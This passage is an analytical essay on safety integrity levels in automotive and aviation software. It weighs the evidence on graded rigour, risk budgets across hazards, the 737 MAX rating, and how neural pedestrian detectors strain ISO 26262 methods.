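The fleet's recordings are more useful for this purpose than its crash count. A company can search them for cases where the lidar detected a person and the camera network did not, and use those cases to estimate the network's miss rate. The estimate would still leave out people whom both missed.

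Software updates can also undermine predictions from past driving, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, and the 271 million miles cover a period of development. Andreasyan and colleagues note that each over-the-air update creates new work to validate the system, check for regressions and regenerate the evidence.

Suppose Waymo installs a new version of its driving software in every car. In a month, the fleet drives about 17 million miles and, at its average rate, has about 11 injury crashes. If the update doubled that rate, the company would probably notice within the month, after about 11 additional crashes. A 20% increase could take more than a year to detect. If the update introduced a fault that causes one crash in 100 million miles, the chance of seeing such a crash in the first month would be only about one in six.

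Companies can test an update on old recordings before releasing it. Werling and colleagues save the raw sensor data from their track tests so that they can run each new version of the software on the same 1,000 encounters. This works well for checking whether a new perception network detects what was there. It works less well for planning, because other drivers might have reacted differently if the new software had steered differently.

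Developers who use the same recordings too often can also end up tuning a network to them, and good results then show only that the network handles those recordings. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the validation data separate and restricting the development team's access to it. A carmaker that updates its detector every few weeks needs a regular supply of new recordings as well as an archive of old ones.

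## Is grading by level an adequate way to control risk?

Grading by level is a reasonable way to divide up effort, but it isn't enough to control risk. There is very little evidence that software developed at a higher level causes fewer dangerous failures, and a car can be too dangerous overall even if every hazard has a suitable level. Critics have made similar points about safety integrity levels (SILs) in other industries for over 20 years, and neural networks make some of these criticisms harder to answer.

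### Does more rigour mean fewer dangerous failures?

McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked how much evidence there is that risk varies with the level. The best-known comparison since then comes from aviation, where the software standard DO-178B has levels from A (the strictest) to E. ASILs run in the opposite direction, with A the least strict.

Andy German's *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003) reports on searches for anomalies in finished avionics code, done without running it, for programs ranging from flight control to anti-skid brakes. Level A code did not have a significantly lower anomaly rate than Level B code, even though only Level A requires MC/DC testing. This matters for cars because ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC only at ASIL D.

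The choice of programming language seemed to matter much more:

| Language | Average lines per anomaly | Anomalies in 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6 to 38 | 2,600 to 16,700 |
| Ada | 40 | 2,500 |
| SPARK | 250 | 400 |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share is the same for each language, 100,000 lines of Ada would contain about 25 such anomalies, and the same amount of SPARK would contain about four.

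These results don't show that levels are useless. They compare only two neighbouring levels, and German doesn't say how many programs were at each. Static analysis and testing also find different errors, so MC/DC testing may have removed errors that the analysts would not have counted.

Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, compared a real project with its target. The developers followed a process for SIL 1, the lowest level, and wrote 200,000 lines of code. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. If developers fix each fault after its first failure and the pattern of use stays the same, the failure rate after testing is at most

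> λ ≤ N / (e · T)

If a system starts with N dangerous faults and is tested for T hours, the worst case is one dangerous failure every eT/N hours, where e is about 2.718. After 1,060 hours of testing, that is one dangerous failure every 2,880 hours with one fault, or every 1,440 hours with two. SIL 1 allows at most one in 100,000 hours.

The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the worst case was probably too pessimistic. But even Bishop's most optimistic estimate was one dangerous failure in 14,000 hours. The system was still safe enough for its purpose because other safeguards prevented most of the harm.

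Bishop also points out that the same methods leave more faults in a larger program. At three faults per thousand lines, a 1,000-line program has three faults and a million-line program has 3,000. The list of methods for any given level therefore can't correspond to a single failure rate.

The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives one reason extra rigour may achieve less than expected. Developers of critical systems do far more reviews, documentation and testing than other developers, but their underlying methods are the same. If a method can't find a certain kind of error, using it more thoroughly won't help much.

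### The record in aviation

The best evidence for the graded approach is aviation's safety record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, notes that over 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft on a passenger flight to software failure. Daniels finds this comforting but surprising, and knows of no public evidence that defect rates differ between the standard's levels.

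In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway find the safety record unconvincing as evidence for standards. Careful developers might follow a standard and also build safe software, without the standard being the reason the software is safe. At a 2014 workshop on the subject, several participants thought the best teams would continue to build acceptably safe software without any standards. Graydon and Holloway include ISO 26262 among the standards about which little is known.

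Better data will be hard to get. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains that critical software should be so good that nobody expects to see it fail, which leaves researchers with almost no failures to count.

Ladkin (2015), in *Standards and Reform*, gives a good argument against abolishing levels for lack of proof. If standards could include only proven procedures, they would have to drop risk analysis too. Ladkin knows of no case in which engineers built a system both with and without risk analysis and compared the results. But this argument doesn't justify having four levels with a particular list of methods for each.

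McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, proposes a more practical test of whether the requirements at higher levels reduce uncertainty about the software more than those at lower levels. Experts could first examine this on paper, then run experiments with students, and finally use company data. McDermid suspects that EN 50128, a railway software standard, would fail this test.

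The lack of evidence is a strong objection to treating a level as proof of a low failure rate. Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* describes this mistake. A customer asks for a SIL 3 system, the developers follow the SIL 3 process, and they conclude that they have built a SIL 3 system. The process gives them some evidence, but usually not enough to show that they met the target. Developers of a neural network have even less reason to draw that conclusion, because they can't use many of the prescribed methods.

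### Small risks add up

Engineers who use ASILs deal with hazards one at a time, and no later step adds up the risks that remain. Suppose a carmaker accepts a risk of at most t from each of n hazards:

> rᵢ ≤ t for every hazard i

The total risk, R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, can then be as high as n · t.

Suppose a driverless car has 18 hazards, the number in the American bus study, and each has an invented limit of one death per 100 million hours. Each limit is a tenth of the EU's indicative figure for a whole driverless vehicle, which is ten deaths per 100 million hours. Together, though, the hazards could cause 18 deaths in that time, almost twice the EU figure. A million such cars, each driving 400 hours a year, could kill 72 people a year, compared with 40 at the EU figure.

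Expected deaths add up this way even if several hazards share a cause, as long as nobody counts a death twice. If engineers split "misses a pedestrian" into "misses a pedestrian by day" and "misses a pedestrian at night", and give each its own limit, they double the permitted risk without changing the car.

With an explicit risk budget, engineers start from the total and divide it up. In this example, they might reserve a tenth for hazards nobody has thought of. If missed pedestrians are especially hard to prevent, that hazard can keep its original allowance while the others get less:

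| Deaths per 100 million hours | Separate limits | Risk budget |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 1 | 1 |
| The other 17 hazards | 17 | 8 |
| Reserve for unknown hazards | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 10 |

The other 17 hazards must now average less than half their former limit. Engineers can make the largest reductions where they are cheapest. Werling and colleagues used this kind of budget for BMW's traffic-jam system.

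Defenders of levels can reply that real hazards rarely all reach their limits, and that a budget is only as reliable as its estimates. The second reply is more serious, because an engineer who does not know how often a network misses pedestrians can still enter a number in the table, making the total look more certain than it is.

Even so, the objection is correct that a complete set of ASILs doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. This matters more for a driverless car with dozens of serious hazards than for a single assistance function with an attentive driver. A rough risk budget can at least reveal a total that is ten times too high.

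### Software that works as specified

Graydon and Holloway distinguish correct software, which meets its specification, from safe software. They cite evidence that errors in requirements may be a bigger problem than errors in code. Daniels gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that overran the runway in Warsaw. The software had followed its requirements, but they were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

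An ASIL rating based on malfunctions mainly leads developers to make a function more dependable, but the risk may lie elsewhere. Salem and colleagues explain that IEC 61508 separates two questions that ISO 26262 combines: how much a safety measure can reduce the risk, and how likely the measure is to work when needed.

Suppose 1,000 pedestrians would be hit without automatic braking. The original system can prevent 80% of these collisions when it works as built, and it works as built 99% of the time:

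| Version of the brake | Can prevent | Works as built | Collisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 99% | 208 |
| Fewer malfunctions | 80% | 99.99% | 200 |
| Better recognition | 90% | 99% | 109 |

Reducing malfunctions by a factor of 100 prevents eight more collisions, better recognition prevents 99 more, and fitting the system at all prevents 792. Graydon and Holloway similarly argue that although ISO 26262 covers how a carmaker develops electronic stability control, the choice to include it may matter more for safety.

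One answer is to rate what the car does, whatever the cause. Nolte and colleagues recommend this, as do Werling and colleagues. The safety goal could simply be to prevent collisions with pedestrians. Specialists would then look separately for broken electronics, weak sensors, AI errors and gaps in the specification that could cause such a collision.

Assigning ASIL D to a missed pedestrian corrects the rating but not the methods that come with it. The software tables in ISO 26262 still recommend code coverage and design inspections, which do little to improve recognition. This is an objection to using ISO 26262 alone, but not to combining it with suitable requirements for the network's performance.

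### Arguing a function down a level

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how unsafe requirements and a low rating can combine. Its MCAS software could push the nose down automatically. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, *Correctness by Construction* (2020), a mailing-list discussion, concluded that MCAS had apparently worked as specified. The engineers seem to have considered only a single activation, but MCAS could activate repeatedly until the stabiliser was in its full nose-down position.

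Boeing had rated the worst failure of MCAS "major", not "catastrophic", which put the software at Level C. In another message to the list, Dewi Daniels (2020) calls Boeing's reasons for the lower rating very poor and adds that a Level C function would have received little regulatory oversight. According to the discussion, Boeing also changed the conditions under which MCAS activated without revisiting the hazard analysis.

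Closer scrutiny of the requirements might have prevented the crashes, but more thorough coding and testing against the same requirements probably would not have. So the most important consequence of the low level in this case was probably the lack of attention from outside the design team.

Carmakers have a similar incentive to choose a lower level. If analysts lower a function from ASIL C to B, the independent safety assessment is no longer mandatory and the hardware failure target becomes only a recommendation. A slightly more optimistic assumption about how well the driver would respond to a hazard can be enough to lower the level. This doesn't show how often carmakers choose a level for convenience.

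As a partial safeguard, ISO 26262 already requires someone from outside the department to review the hazard analysis, whatever level it assigns. Other approaches have the same weakness. For example, a carmaker with a risk budget could use an optimistic estimate of how often people step into the road. Strengthening the review, and repeating it whenever the function changes, would therefore make more sense than abolishing the levels.

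Redmill describes another way a level can lead a team to do too little. British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers often can't tell what is practicable until they compare designs, but they set the level before that. If a cheap second sensor would make a pedestrian braking system much safer, already meeting ASIL B is not a good reason to leave it out.

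### Basic checks at every level

A low level also does harm if it lets developers skip checks that their other evidence depends on. The clearest example is independent test data, which the German scheme gave its top mark at every level.

Ullrich and colleagues conclude that AI assurance must use data regardless of the overall safety approach, because a network's behaviour depends on its training data and on the inputs it receives in use. They also recommend monitoring whether the assumptions behind the training data still hold. SMIRK's safety check is one way to do this.

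A graded scheme can still set demanding requirements at its lowest level. As Redmill describes IEC 61508, SIL 1 already requires sound engineering, thorough verification and validation, full documentation and independent assessment, and higher levels add to these. ISO 26262 has a lower minimum in one respect, since ASIL A doesn't require independent assessment.

Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, argues for abandoning SILs. Grading assumes that the best methods are too expensive for low-risk systems, but Thomas cites projects that greatly reduced defects while saving money. If good methods pay for themselves, developers should use them on every system. Thomas also thinks that targets nobody can verify make developers concentrate on satisfying the standard instead of making the system safe.

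Thomas would require every safety system to have a formal specification and to be written in a programming language with a mathematically defined meaning. The evidence would have to be either an independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing. Developers could depart from these requirements only if the main parties agreed and settled who would be liable for an accident.

This would suit the brake logic better than the pedestrian network. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so the team would need an exception or would have to rely on testing, which can't directly show very low failure rates. The cost argument is also weaker for a network, because although finding a coding error early saves work later, a team has to pay for every additional set of photographs, such as those of people lying in the road on foggy nights.

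Checks that take little effort and support all the other evidence, such as keeping the test data separate, should clearly apply at every level, but there is much less reason to apply every labor-intensive method to every function.

### The case for grading

The main argument for grading is that time and money are limited. Suppose a team has 100 days to work on two functions, one of which starts with 100 times as much risk as the other. Assume also that doubling the time spent on a function halves its remaining risk:

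| How the team divides its time | Days on each function | Total remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50 and 50 | 2.02 |
| About ten to one | 91 and 9 | 1.21 |
| In proportion to the danger | 99 and 1 | 2.01 |

Giving more time to the dangerous function reduces the total risk by 40%. But giving it nearly all the time is no better than an equal split, because the other function then gets almost no attention. Under these assumptions, grading works best when even the lowest level gets a reasonable minimum of time. The example also assumes that effort reliably reduces risk, which researchers have found hard to demonstrate.

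Levels also give companies a common language, so a carmaker that orders an ASIL B component from a supplier doesn't have to negotiate every document and test from scratch. Redmill accepts that levels are convenient but doesn't consider them indispensable, since engineers could state the required failure rate directly. That alternative is less useful under ISO 26262, which has no failure rates for software.

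However, a common language of levels can mislead when people use it to label components. Redmill objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump" because whether a component is safe depends on where it is used. An "ASIL B pedestrian detector" trained only on data from German roads in summer, for example, might not be safe in winter or in another country. Redmill suggests that suppliers provide a small safety case with each component, covering how they developed it, who assessed it, how they tested it and how it has performed in use.

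Auditors benefit as well, because a level gives them a minimum to check. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a standard might work mainly by letting certifiers withhold approval until the developers improve the design, even if the standard's requirements are imperfect. Standards may also teach developers good practice and keep out companies that can't meet them.

This is probably the best defence of levels, because it holds even without proof that each method reduces failures. But it requires competent assessors who are willing to refuse approval, and a rating high enough to involve them.

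### Koopman and the broken V

Philip Koopman, the main author of UL 4600, thinks machine learning undermines the usual way of building confidence in a system. Nolte and colleagues quote the phrase "Machine Learning breaks the Vee" from a 2024 talk by Koopman.

The V is a common diagram of safety engineering. Its left side shows engineers dividing the car's requirements into smaller ones, down to individual units of code. Its right side shows them testing each unit, then each subsystem, and finally the whole car against the matching requirements. Careful work on the left gives engineers good reason to expect a safe system, and the tests on the right confirm or refute that expectation.

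A simple calculation shows why the initial confidence matters. Suppose a detector is either good, failing once in 10,000 encounters, or bad, failing once in 100. Both of these teams then see it pass 100 independent tests:

| Confidence that it is good before testing | Confidence after 100 passes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98% |
| 50% | 73% |

The less confident team would need about 400 passes to reach 98%. In ordinary software, the stricter methods at ASIL D are supposed to provide more initial confidence than those at ASIL A. If those methods don't work on a neural network, giving it a higher level doesn't provide that confidence. This helps explain why Koopman objects to releasing cars in stages on the basis of tests and experience alone.

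Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning isn't the only reason the V-model fails. Driverless cars operate in an open world, where developers can't foresee every situation, and this is a problem for hand-written software too. The risks they consider specific to AI are mainly inadequate datasets, unpredictable responses to small changes and models that nobody can understand. They recommend that engineers first analyse how the car should behave, without considering the technology, and then address the risks specific to AI.

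They are right that replacing the network with ordinary code wouldn't reveal a hazard the developers had overlooked. But Koopman's criticism is strongest once someone notices the hazard, because a programmer can add a rule to ordinary code and a colleague can inspect it, whereas a team that retrains a network has to measure whether it learned the right thing.

In practice, the two positions are fairly close. Nolte and colleagues call traditional engineering rigour a necessary condition for safe AI. They also say, citing Koopman's 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, that a company with a good safety culture must be able to ground its whole fleet if it discovers a severe problem.

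Koopman's idea of harm is also broader than the one in ISO 26262. Nolte and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Koopman and Widen when discussing driverless cars that obstruct emergency services. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may contribute to a death without hitting anyone, which is hard to rate on a severity scale designed for crash injuries.

### Common duties plus graded ones

Many of these criticisms are compatible with a hybrid, in which every safety-related function has to meet the same basic requirements and more dangerous functions have to meet additional ones. Redmill's description of SIL 1 as a foundation already has this structure. Thomas proposes a core set of properties for all safety systems, though without any levels above it. For a pedestrian detector, a hybrid could look like this:

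| Subject | At every level | Stricter at higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Independent review of the rating, repeated after changes | More independent assessment of the finished detector |
| Data | Separate test images, including everyone the car is likely to meet | More combinations of light, weather and posture |
| Performance | A measured miss rate, with its uncertainty | A lower permitted miss rate |
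| Design | A safe response when the network is unsure | Diverse sensors or an independent backup |
| Use | Monitoring and a way to withdraw the function | More extensive monitoring and faster action |

A risk budget for the whole car could set the permitted miss rates. This would prevent the total risk from growing unnoticed as engineers add functions or split hazards into smaller ones.

To help with redundant designs, Bishop also suggests separating the level of the whole safety function from the level of the software in each part, and giving developers credit when different parts are unlikely to fail together. In a car, this would address the limitation that Werling and colleagues found in ISO 26262, which gives their three-sensor design no such credit.

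The hardest choice is what minimum to require at every level. If the minimum is too low, a carmaker can still avoid important checks by arguing for a lower rating. If the minimum is too high, the carmaker may leave a useful safety function out of its cheaper cars, and more people could die than if it had fitted an imperfect one. The minimum should therefore consist mainly of checks that cost little compared with developing the function.

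Researchers could test whether the requirements added at higher levels are worth the extra work. Daniels proposed an experiment for aviation in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D, while another would work through Levels C, B and A and count the defects found at each stage. SMIRK would suit an automotive version, since its code and safety case are public. One team could apply only the common requirements, and another could add those for ASIL B and then ASIL D. If the extra work revealed no additional dangerous errors, that would be a good reason to change the requirements.
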